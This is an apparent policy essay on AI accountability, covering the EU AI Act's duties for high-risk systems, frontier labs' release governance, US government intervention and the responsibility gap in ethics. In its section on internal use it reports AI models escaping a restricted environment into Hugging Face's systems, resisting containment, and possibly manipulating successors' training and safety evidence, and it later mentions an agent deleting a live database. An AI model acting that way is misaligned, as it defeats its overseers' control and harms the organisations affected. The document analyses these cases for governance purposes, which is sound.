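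On a recruitment tool, the CE marking records the provider's judgement of its own product, though a customer could easily mistake it for evidence of independent testing. There are practical reasons for this. The provider knows the tool best, and a regulator can inspect the documents later, which gives the provider a reason to be careful. Outside assessors are also scarce, as the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo notes in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), so requiring one for every listed system would probably cause long delays. Still, the provider wants to sell the tool, and it both judges the risk and checks its own judgement before any customer uses it.

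### What the employer has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the logistics firm's duties. The firm must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the tool, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the tool on them. If it has reason to think that the tool may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the rules. Before using the tool on existing staff, for instance to choose whom to promote, it must tell them and their representatives.

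How much oversight the applicants get depends heavily on the provider's instructions. Say 4,000 people apply, the recruiters pick 200 from the top of the list, and the provider instructs the firm to read one in 20 of the remaining applications. That makes 190 CVs, or nine and a half hours at three minutes each. Article 26 leaves the firm free to organise its own resources, so the firm decides who reads them and how much time to allow. If the instructions only recommend "a suitable sample", the firm also decides how many to read. The provider has a commercial reason to write the vaguer version, since customers buy the tool to save recruiters' time.

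Article 26 also does not specify what overseers need the authority to do. A recruiter may have the authority to move an applicant up the list but not to stop the firm from using the tool, because the duty to suspend use falls on the firm.

The firm cannot avoid responsibility by saying it only bought the software. In November 2026 the Commission published guidelines on the Act's separate transparency rules. The law firm Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) reports that the guidelines define a deployer as whoever assumes "responsibility over the decision to deploy the system" and over how it is used. But Article 26 does not require the firm to write down its decision to deploy the system, give reasons for it or record who made it.

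Article 27 requires some deployers to produce a written assessment of a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, for all the listed uses except critical infrastructure. It also applies to anyone who uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city council that bought the recruitment tool would therefore have to complete an assessment, as would a bank that bought a credit-scoring system, but the logistics firm would not.

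*Article 27*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, would require the council to describe how, how often and for how long it will use the tool, which groups the tool is likely to affect and what harm they could suffer. The council would also have to describe the human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, or on one by the provider, but must update the information if circumstances change. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results, but doesn't need the authority's approval. Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the council must abandon the tool, and doesn't require any particular official to sign the assessment.

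The exemption for ordinary private employers is hard to reconcile with the reasons for treating recruitment tools as high-risk. The Commission's draft guidelines point out that hiring decisions affect people's careers and livelihoods, and that employers have more power and information than applicants. Both points apply as much to the logistics firm as to the council. The firm will often have to carry out a data protection impact assessment under other EU law. This overlaps with the assessment required by Article 27, and public bodies can reuse parts of one for the other. But a data protection assessment focuses on the processing of personal data, and the firm does not routinely have to send it to a regulator.

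### When the employer becomes the provider

Article 25 lists three ways in which a deployer can take on the provider's duties after the sale.

The logistics firm becomes the provider if it puts its own name or trademark on the recruitment tool, although a contract can allocate the duties differently. It also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies the tool and the tool remains high-risk. Under the definition included in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects the tool's compliance or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the tool. Retraining the tool on the firm's own hiring records could well qualify, because the tool might learn the firm's past prejudices from them.

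The third way is to change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. Firms could easily do this without realising it. If the logistics firm sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants instead of buying the recruitment tool, and the chatbot's maker did not intend it for recruitment, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must then manage the risks, design the oversight, write the technical documentation and carry out the conformity assessment for software it did not build.

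The original provider normally has to cooperate with the new provider and supply the information it needs, unless the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the logistics firm could be responsible for a system it knows very little about. Separate rules and a voluntary code of practice apply to the makers of the underlying general-purpose models, but these do not relieve the firm of its duties as a provider.

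The rule puts responsibility on the party that chose the dangerous use, and only that party could have decided against it. A firm that cannot get the evidence it needs should not use the chatbot to rank applicants. But the Act relies on the firm to recognise that it has become a provider, and a recruitment manager who has just written instructions for a chatbot is unlikely to realise this.

### What the Act leaves open

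The Act places nearly all these duties on organisations. A provider or deployer can be an individual, such as a sole trader, but in a company the duty belongs to the company. Bovens describes this as holding the organisation to account, and it makes enforcement simpler.

Supporters of a named decision-maker would find this inadequate, because nobody inside the company has to answer personally for the launch. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), comes a little closer to their view in a guide to Article 14, which places final responsibility for a system's actions on people at the provider and the organisation using it. But the guide isn't binding and doesn't specify which people. The Act allows, but doesn't require, a company to use its accountability framework to name one person with the power to refuse.

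The Act also sets no measure of effective oversight, though Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee "effectively" and Article 26 requires competent overseers. If the logistics firm planted 100 wrong scores in the ranking and its recruiters caught 30, the firm couldn't tell from the Act whether that was enough. Counting how often recruiters override the tool wouldn't settle the question either, because a rate of 2% could mean that the tool is accurate or that nobody is paying attention.

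The draft guidelines come closest to describing good review in their discussion of software that looks for unusual patterns in past decisions. The European Commission interprets "proper" human review there as meaningful and comprehensive, and expects the reviewer to consider the evidence behind the original decision as well as the software's result. A recruiter who followed that rule would read the CV as well as the score. But the rule concerns when a provider may claim an exemption, and it isn't a test for high-risk systems. A technical standard on human oversight might supply such a test, and a draft was in development in December 2025, according to AESIA's guide.

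### The delay and the reasons for it

The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for the uses listed in Annex III were due to apply. It moved that date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The postponement covers the duties of both providers and deployers, including those on human oversight.

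EU lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay, which were that harmonised standards were late and that national authorities were slow to be set up. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, says that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and its extension to August 2025. The quality management standard came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development. In Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council, which represents independent assessors, says that many member states had also missed the August 2025 deadline for designating authorities. Until they did, nobody could officially appoint the assessors.

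The lack of harmonised standards matters a great deal when providers assess themselves. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Without a standard, the maker of the recruitment tool has to work out what effective oversight means and then assess itself against its own interpretation.

Critics object to the delay for opposite reasons. When the Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, Agustín Reyna, head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Euronews that they amounted to deregulation almost entirely for the benefit of Big Tech. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the delay leaves the Act's faults in place. She argues that standards meant to cover healthcare, policing and education alike may suit none of them, and that providers may still be waiting for standards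 at the new deadline. That could happen because lawmakers chose fixed dates, and the rules will apply in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The case for delay is stronger for the provider's technical duties than for the deployer's. The logistics firm can give its recruiters time and authority, and tell applicants that software is ranking them, without a European standard. It depends on the provider's instructions for some of its oversight, but lawmakers could have introduced the simpler duties first.

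The delay also gives providers longer to use a transitional rule. A high-risk system already on the market before the new date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply regardless. According to Legal 500, whether the rule applies depends on the system's type and model. A company that starts selling its recruitment tool to private employers in November 2027 could avoid the high-risk rules for years if it doesn't significantly change the design.

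## Who decides whether the most capable models are released

Under the AI Act, the maker of a recruitment tool usually judges the risk of its own product. The companies that make frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models, mostly do the same, though the possible harm is much greater. A frontier model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. It could also break into well-protected computer systems or act against the wishes of the people running it. Most of the victims would have had no say in the model's release, and many would never have used it.

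Some people think developers should decide, under policies they have published, because they know the models best. Others think a company competing with rivals should not have the final say on risks that fall on everyone else. In June 2026 the US government began to intervene in releases, although it had no licensing law to act under.

### Why developers might be the best judges

A developer can test a model in ways that an outsider usually cannot. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, staff try to find out what a determined attacker could get out of a model by testing a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, on its most powerful settings and with the best supporting software available. An outsider with only the public version would get frequent refusals and might learn little about what the model could do without them. OpenAI treats even its own results as a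 lower limit, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

The most accurate tests also change often, so in October 2024 Anthropic decided against having its board approve tests in advance. A regulator that had to consult the public before changing a test would probably take even longer to update its tests.

Supporters of this view want developers to follow published policies rather than decide in private, case by case. A company that publishes its policy settles what it will require before it has a finished model to sell, and outsiders can then check whether it does what it promised. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, lists twelve developers with such policies.

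Anthropic claims in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that making certain safeguards a condition of launching more capable models pushed its staff to develop better filters for questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. It put the stronger safeguards into use in May 2025. Anthropic is assessing its own policy here, but some competitors did adopt similar filters. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one. A policy can also delay a company's own work, as when OpenAI paused part of its development for two weeks in the summer of 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

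### From the risk report to the decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Staff experts first assess the risks of the company's models and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues look for gaps and weak arguments, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The two decision-makers then receive the report and the comments, and decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or deployment can go ahead. The policy does not specify what happens if they disagree.

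They then share their decision, the report and the internal comments with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that can choose directors. The board and the trust usually learn of the decision after it has been made. Their explicit approval is required only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on what Anthropic calls a marginal risk analysis, the argument that its model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose it. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's log of changes, the trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the company's choice of reviewers.

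Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each new model. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. The Responsible Scaling Officer must also approve relevant deployment decisions, including those made between reports.

Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has passed the company's threshold for automating AI research. A model passes that threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. In February 2026 Anthropic said that its models did not yet require such a review, though it was running trial ones. The reviewers would receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and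 have 30 days to comment, but the chief executive and the officer would already have decided by then. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier.

OpenAI staff compile one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group reads both and can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. OpenAI says the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". Risk acceptance means almost the same thing in the American military standard.

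OpenAI's advisory group is not independent of the person it advises. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and may make decisions without it. The board has more power because it can reverse a decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information. Anthropic's directors could presumably overrule their chief executive too, but the company's policy gives them no explicit role in reversing an ordinary decision.

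OpenAI's arrangements may soon change. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. The company and the Financial Times also disagree about the staff who do the work. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company said that the team still existed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). In a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which is looser than the 2025 wording.

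Google DeepMind is the hardest to question, because its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does not identify who decides. Staff develop safeguards and assess the remaining risk. For the most dangerous capabilities, they also write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company then releases the model only if "the appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable, which could mean an executive, a committee or several committees in turn. In the framework's single paragraph on governance, the company says it has clearly allocated responsibilities at every level, but does not say who holds them. A commentary on the update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

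| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Staff experts | Staff, in two reports | Staff, with a safety case for the most dangerous capabilities |
| Who advises | Colleagues, and usually outside experts | Safety Advisory Group | Internal and external experts as needed |
| Who accepts the risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designate | An unnamed "governance function" |
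| What the board or trust may do | Both must approve if marginal risk is a major argument; the trust can request outside review | The board can reverse the decision | Not specified for individual releases |

These policies only partly satisfy people who want a named person to answer for each launch. Anthropic and OpenAI promise corrective action when someone breaks the policy, but a chief executive who follows every step has not broken it, even if the risk they accepted turns out to be disastrous. British regulators could fine TSB's chief information officer for failing to take reasonable steps, but no comparable outside body judges whether executives at these companies have taken them.

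### Laws that hold companies to their own policies

The EU and two American states have made parts of this system compulsory while leaving the release decision with the developer.

The AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety, rights or society. A company can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that it complies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code.

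Under Commitment 4, a signatory must decide in advance how it will judge whether a systemic risk is acceptable. It normally defines measurable risk tiers for each type of harm, based on what a model can do. It then compares the model with the tiers, allowing a margin for error, and may go ahead with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model, and assess the risks again.

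OpenAI, for example, wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the code and with Californian law. The framework has three tiers of cyberattack capability. At the second, a model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. At the third, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. As a safety margin, OpenAI treats a model as having reached a tier if the company cannot rule that out. It also records why it finds the risks acceptable and what might later undermine that judgement. OpenAI can still release a model in a high tier if the safeguards are sufficient for that tier, and the code lets the company make the first judgement of whether they are.

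Commitment 8 requires signatories to assign responsibility for four tasks within the company: overseeing the management of systemic risk, managing the risks, monitoring and supporting that work, and checking that it is adequate. A company can comply by having a board committee oversee risk management, making the executives who run research or products answer for the risks they create, and giving the monitoring to an executive who runs neither. The people responsible also need enough staff, money and information, and the company should protect employees who raise concerns.

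This resembles the British rules for bankers, but without the personal penalties. It can also divide authority awkwardly. OpenAI makes the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing systemic risk under the EU rules, while the chief executive in the United States accepts the risk under the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI does not say whether the Irish board could stop a European launch that the chief executive had approved.

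California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure staff carry it out, and how the company uses its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively itself. The developer must follow its framework and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. That is little for a company of this size, although a public finding that it had broken its own framework might hurt it more. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

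New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, now takes a similar approach. It requires developers to publish a framework, set up internal governance to implement it and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court could have decided that a developer had accepted too much risk. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that ban, leaving the state mainly to check that the developer has a procedure and follows it.

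Supporters of developer control can reasonably argue that these laws make company policies more than promises. A company in California can no longer publish a framework and ignore it, but it can still rewrite the framework and decide how much risk to accept.

### Why a competitor might judge badly even if it is honest

Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on outsiders, while the company's own losses are limited. Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $1 billion in sales and cut the probability of a $5 trillion catastrophe by one in 1,000. The delay would save society an expected $5 billion. But if the developer is worth $900 billion, its shareholders cannot lose more than that, so the delay would save them an expected $900 million and cost them $1 billion. Executives would therefore have a financial reason to launch even if they understood the risk perfectly.

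Executives may care about more than shareholders, and Anthropic's trust exists partly for that reason. Competition can still change what a careful company considers acceptable. Anthropic used to promise to bring the risks from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise in February 2026 and now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. That may be right, but any developer that thinks itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and most probably do think so.

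The three companies also take each other's behaviour into account. A rival may already have released a model with weak safeguards that gives real help to people who want to make weapons. In that case, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm what the rival did, finds that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces it publicly and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind treats the capabilities and safeguards of other public models as one factor in its ordinary assessment, because a new model adds less risk if similar ones are already available. Anthropic requires the extra approval from its board and trust. Although each rule is sensible by itself, together they mean that one careless release could loosen the standards of several companies without anyone deciding that the total risk was acceptable.

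Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts disagreed about the policy changes OpenAI made when it added its clause in April 2025, though some praised the company for publishing an update at all. Companies can also revise these policies often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Several changes were minor, and some strengthened outside scrutiny, but the company proposed and approved all of them.

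Anthropic recommends that third parties ultimately determine which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether each case is adequate. If countries do this through national regulation, it wants them to harmonise their rules. In the shorter run, it suggests, auditors or standards bodies might review such cases under voluntary arrangements. Anthropic has also promised to delay a model capable of automating AI research until it can make a strong case for safety, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. A regulator with access to several companies could tell whether a competitor is close, but Anthropic warns that it will often not know enough about its competitors to do so.

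### The American government acts as gatekeeper

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, points out that compliance was voluntary and that the order stated it created no licensing requirement. The order was mainly about cybersecurity, according to the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute.

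Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the version for general use. The Brennan Center describes the order as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models altogether, presumably because it could not easily exclude every foreign user, and restored them on 1 July.

In late June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of organisations that the government had vetted. According to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, the company had not planned any restriction and imposed it at the White House's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". The company cooperated because it thought this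 was the best route to wider access.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. A licence is permission that a company must have before it may act. No statute required Anthropic or OpenAI to obtain permission, but after 12 June any developer planning a release had to consider that the government might block the model afterwards. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), whose author had predicted the outcome when Trump signed the order, makes the same argument. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* does too, although the two think tanks are on opposite sides of American politics.

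Just Security, a law and policy journal, explains that the order could not lawfully have created a licensing system because that would have required an existing statute or a new law from Congress. Without one, courts would quickly have blocked the system. This is compatible with the argument about practice, because a developer can win in court and still lose weeks of sales, and it may need the government's goodwill for its next model.

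An applicant for an ordinary licence knows the test, receives a decision by some deadline and can appeal. The developers had few of these protections. The government had taken part of the decision away from the companies without making a named person answer for it. An outsider cannot readily tell which official found Fable 5 too dangerous in June, or what had changed by July.

### Objections to government approval

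Secrecy is the easiest objection to document. The Center for American Progress notes that the administration reportedly completed its "voluntary framework" in early August but did not publish it. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Axios had already described a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in individual companies without clear rules. If the criteria are secret, developers cannot design models to meet them, and the public cannot tell whether officials applied them fairly.

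People who favour outside approval reply that this is a reason to improve the system. The tests for approval, the deadline and a summary of the reasons can be made public even if some details, such as how a model breaks into a particular kind of software, have to stay secret. The companies also redact their own reports, so leaving the decision to them would not make all the evidence public.

A more serious worry is political pressure. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration can extract concessions from a developer that needs government approval to earn revenue. It might begin by asking for evidence about hacking and later ask for changes to what a model tells users about politics. A developer would find it hard to refuse if its main product depended on that approval.

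A licensing law could limit the government's power to block a release. Congress could give the decision to an independent agency, restrict it to specified catastrophic risks, require written reasons and let developers appeal to a court. Political pressure would remain, since presidents and legislators also influence independent agencies. But the events of June 2026 suggest that a government can already stop a release without a licensing law. Such a law might therefore restrict the government's power more than expand it, provided it also limited the use of export controls to stop releases.

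Government may also lack people qualified to assess the models. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, called the June interventions an overreaction. He told Politico, according to PYMNTS, that the administration had hired none of the experts it needed and had ended up with an "almost vibes-based system" of approvals. Officials without that expertise may approve every model or block any that worries them.

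These shortages are real, but they do not all favour the companies. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so government specialists know things about that risk that the developer does not. Anthropic cites a RAND study that found that protecting models against the most capable foreign intelligence services would probably require help from national security agencies. A regulator also doesn't have to repeat every test. Drug regulators review trials that manufacturers ran, and an AI regulator could likewise demand evidence from developers and pay specialists to check the most important parts.

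RANE adds that limits on release may slow American companies and help Chinese ones. A 30-day deadline would limit the delay, and Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days. But a government that has found a model too dangerous is unlikely to allow its release just because the deadline has passed, so the harm to American companies depends on how often officials refuse. Developers of models that people can download from elsewhere might also remain outside the system.

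### Outside assessors inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders work closely with them, which may ease the shortage of expertise without giving anyone outside either company a veto.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

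OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation has agreed the scope of its work with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The delay could matter a great deal if it lasted past a launch. Because both sides have to agree on the scope, it could also exclude an awkward subject, although an assessor could decline to take part on those terms. Redactions are harder to judge because readers cannot see what is missing. Under its scaling policy, Anthropic asks the reviewers of its Risk Reports to state whether they agree with its redactions and whether any of the redacted material bears on their disagreements with the company. If embedded assessors could do the same, readers would at least know when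 a redaction had hidden something important.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. An examiner works for a regulator that can restrict a bank's business, while METR can only report what it finds and, if necessary, leave. In Bovens's terms, the assessors can question the company and judge its answers, but someone else, such as the company's board, a customer or a government, has to impose any consequences. Assessors with good access would still give those people better information than a published summary does, and an executive who knows that METR has read the same test results may be less likely to describe them too favorably.

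They may also see models that the public never will.

### A check at release misses use inside the company

Focusing on public release assumes that a model becomes dangerous when outsiders can use it, which is mostly true of a model that helps to make weapons. But a model that acts against its developer's wishes, or that makes AI research much faster, can be dangerous as soon as employees start using it. Anthropic says a model used widely inside an AI company could manipulate the training of its successors and the evidence that staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. A thief could also steal a model that the company never released.

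In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the restricted environment meant to contain them and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A month later, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models were growing with the models' abilities.

The developers' policies cover internal use unevenly. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI requires safeguards during development for models at its highest capability level, but only before deployment for models one level lower. In November it described a stricter practice, with one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. OpenAI also says it trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal uses in which a model can operate tools.

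Google DeepMind requires approval for "high-risk" internal deployments when a model could undermine human control or greatly accelerate AI research. It does not require this approval when the danger is deliberate misuse, because it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient for its own staff. Anthropic has to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. Employees may therefore use the model for weeks before anyone outside the company reads about it.

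California's SB 53 covers part of the gap. A large developer's framework must address catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and the developer must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments. The state cannot use the summary to refuse permission. OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring during training and evaluation as well (*Pacing our model development*). Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, considers voluntary reports insufficient and wants mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate and more visibility into internal deployments.

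A strict check at release could make the problem worse. If approval is slow or uncertain, a developer has more reason to keep its best model for internal use, such as writing code and helping to design the next model. The public would get none of the direct benefits and would still bear some of the risk.

Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, of 24 November 2026, suggests that both companies are close to having to decide whether to release their strongest models. Many employees at both reportedly no longer believe these internal models can be released safely. The models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The report relies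 on insiders, whose views may not be typical of their colleagues.

OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. This does not address the worry about models its staff already use, although the reviews it had described six days earlier partly do. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. Each company would decide when to do so, and the June order gives the government no access to a model that its developer never plans to release.

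## The view that a person must make each consequential decision

Whoever approves a system before launch accepts a risk to strangers. The official who approves the Canadian benefits-screening tool may know roughly how many eligible applicants it will refuse, but not which ones. Some people think such approval is never enough when a decision could deprive someone of life, liberty or livelihood. They want a person to make each of those decisions, however well the software did in testing.

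On this view, the software can still advise. A caseworker may read the tool's recommendation and agree with it, but the refusal must be the caseworker's own decision, so they cannot click "refuse" without opening the file. Supporters appeal to dignity, responsibility and reversibility, which do not always support the same arrangement.

### Dignity, responsibility and reversibility

The argument from dignity concerns how a decision treats someone, whatever its result. Suppose the tool refuses benefits to a woman with a fluctuating illness because her record resembles those of people who went back to work. She could tell a caseworker that she can work on some days and cannot stand up on others. The caseworker could understand how that affects her life and ask about something that isn't on the form. Software might process the same words and reach the same answer, but the state would then have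 refused her an income without anyone who understands illness or poverty considering her case.

This argument depends on the claim that software cannot understand her case in the way that matters, so software that makes fewer errors does not weaken it. A program that can discuss her symptoms at length makes the claim harder to defend, though supporters can reply that the understanding they mean requires being able to fall ill too, and to feel ashamed of treating her badly. The argument also depends on the caseworker having time to listen.

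According to the argument from responsibility, if an AI tool wrongly refuses an applicant and no person decided her case, there may be nobody she can fairly blame. A caseworker who refused her would at least have made a choice and could have chosen differently.

Reversibility is the most practical of the three. A person who decides each case can stop errors that approval before launch missed because nobody foresaw them. If another agency changed its file format and the tool began to read blank fields as high incomes, a caseworker might notice on the first morning that a man in a care home supposedly earned $900,000 a year. An annual review would find the fault only after thousands of refusals. Baum and Laux point out that people who set limits in advance or read the logs afterwards can shape future decisions, but only someone who can step in before an output takes effect can change that decision.

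How strong this argument is depends on what the department can put right later. It can repay a benefit with interest, but it can't always repair the damage done by months without money, and nobody can undo a death. The argument also fails where there is no time to intervene. Baum and Laux give the example of emergency braking in a self-driving car, which happens too fast for anyone to correct, so people can help only by setting the braking thresholds beforehand.

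### The responsibility gap

The argument from responsibility rests on the principle, set out in Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts, be able to decide freely and have alternatives. Ordinary machines fit this principle. The manufacturer explains in a manual what the machine will do, and an operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible for the defect.

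This division doesn't work for a machine that keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines lifts in an office tower that adapt to the flow of passengers. One leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The operator did nothing unusual, and the manufacturer could not have predicted the failure because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. The lift need not have been defective either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors to learn. Nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, and Matthias calls this a responsibility gap.

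Matthias thought that society could not do without such machines, and that people often cannot supervise them because the machines work too fast or have better information. He therefore did not conclude that a person should approve each output. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images in rural areas with no senior pathologist. A pathologist could check every diagnosis, but an area that had one would not need the program. Those who insist on a human decision accept Matthias's premise about control but draw a conclusion he rejected, that nobody should use the machine for serious decisions unless a person can make those decisions.

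In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about weapons. He imagines an aircraft directed by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom a court should try instead.

The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and the more it learns for itself, the less they can predict what it will do. The commanding officer sent it into battle but did not choose the target, and if the weapon really makes its own choices, the officer did not control the attack. Putting the machine on trial makes no sense, because punishment requires something whose suffering people would take seriously. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control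 them but cannot bear full responsibility for what they do.

This matters to Sparrow because he thinks an army fighting a just war owes its enemies, and their grieving relatives, somebody who accepts responsibility for the killing. Punishing the commander anyway would satisfy that duty but would be unjust to the commander. Sparrow therefore thinks it wrong to use highly autonomous weapons for the foreseeable future. He accepts that requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while. But he expects armies to drop that requirement, because combat is getting faster and an enemy can jam the link between the weapon and its supervisor.

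### Replies to the gap

Sparrow reports that armed forces generally hold the officer responsible for choosing to use the weapon, and accepts this answer for existing weapons. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and is responsible for the decision to fire if it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) similarly write in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin for the outcome.

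*The accountability vacuum*, by Medsker and Virmani (2026), makes a similar point about civilian AI agents. When an agent deletes a company's live database, people may treat its autonomy as a full explanation, even though somebody decided what it had permission to delete, somebody designed its training, and somebody authorised its use. Medsker and Virmani still think responsibility is hard to assign, because no single person controlled the whole chain of events.

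Sparrow answers that someone who accepts a risk is responsible for what an unpredictable weapon does, but not for what a weapon chooses to do. He admits that he cannot say precisely what that kind of choice involves, which weakens his argument. The reply to Sparrow is also stronger once it is clear what the officer is responsible for. It would be unfair to convict the officer of murdering the soldiers, but not to punish the officer for sending out a weapon when nobody had tested how it behaved towards people who were surrendering.

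Even if the officer had good evidence and took every reasonable precaution, the weapon might bomb the soldiers anyway. Perhaps nobody would deserve blame for that, but a tribunal could still make the officer explain the decision, because Bovens's kind of accountability does not require blame.

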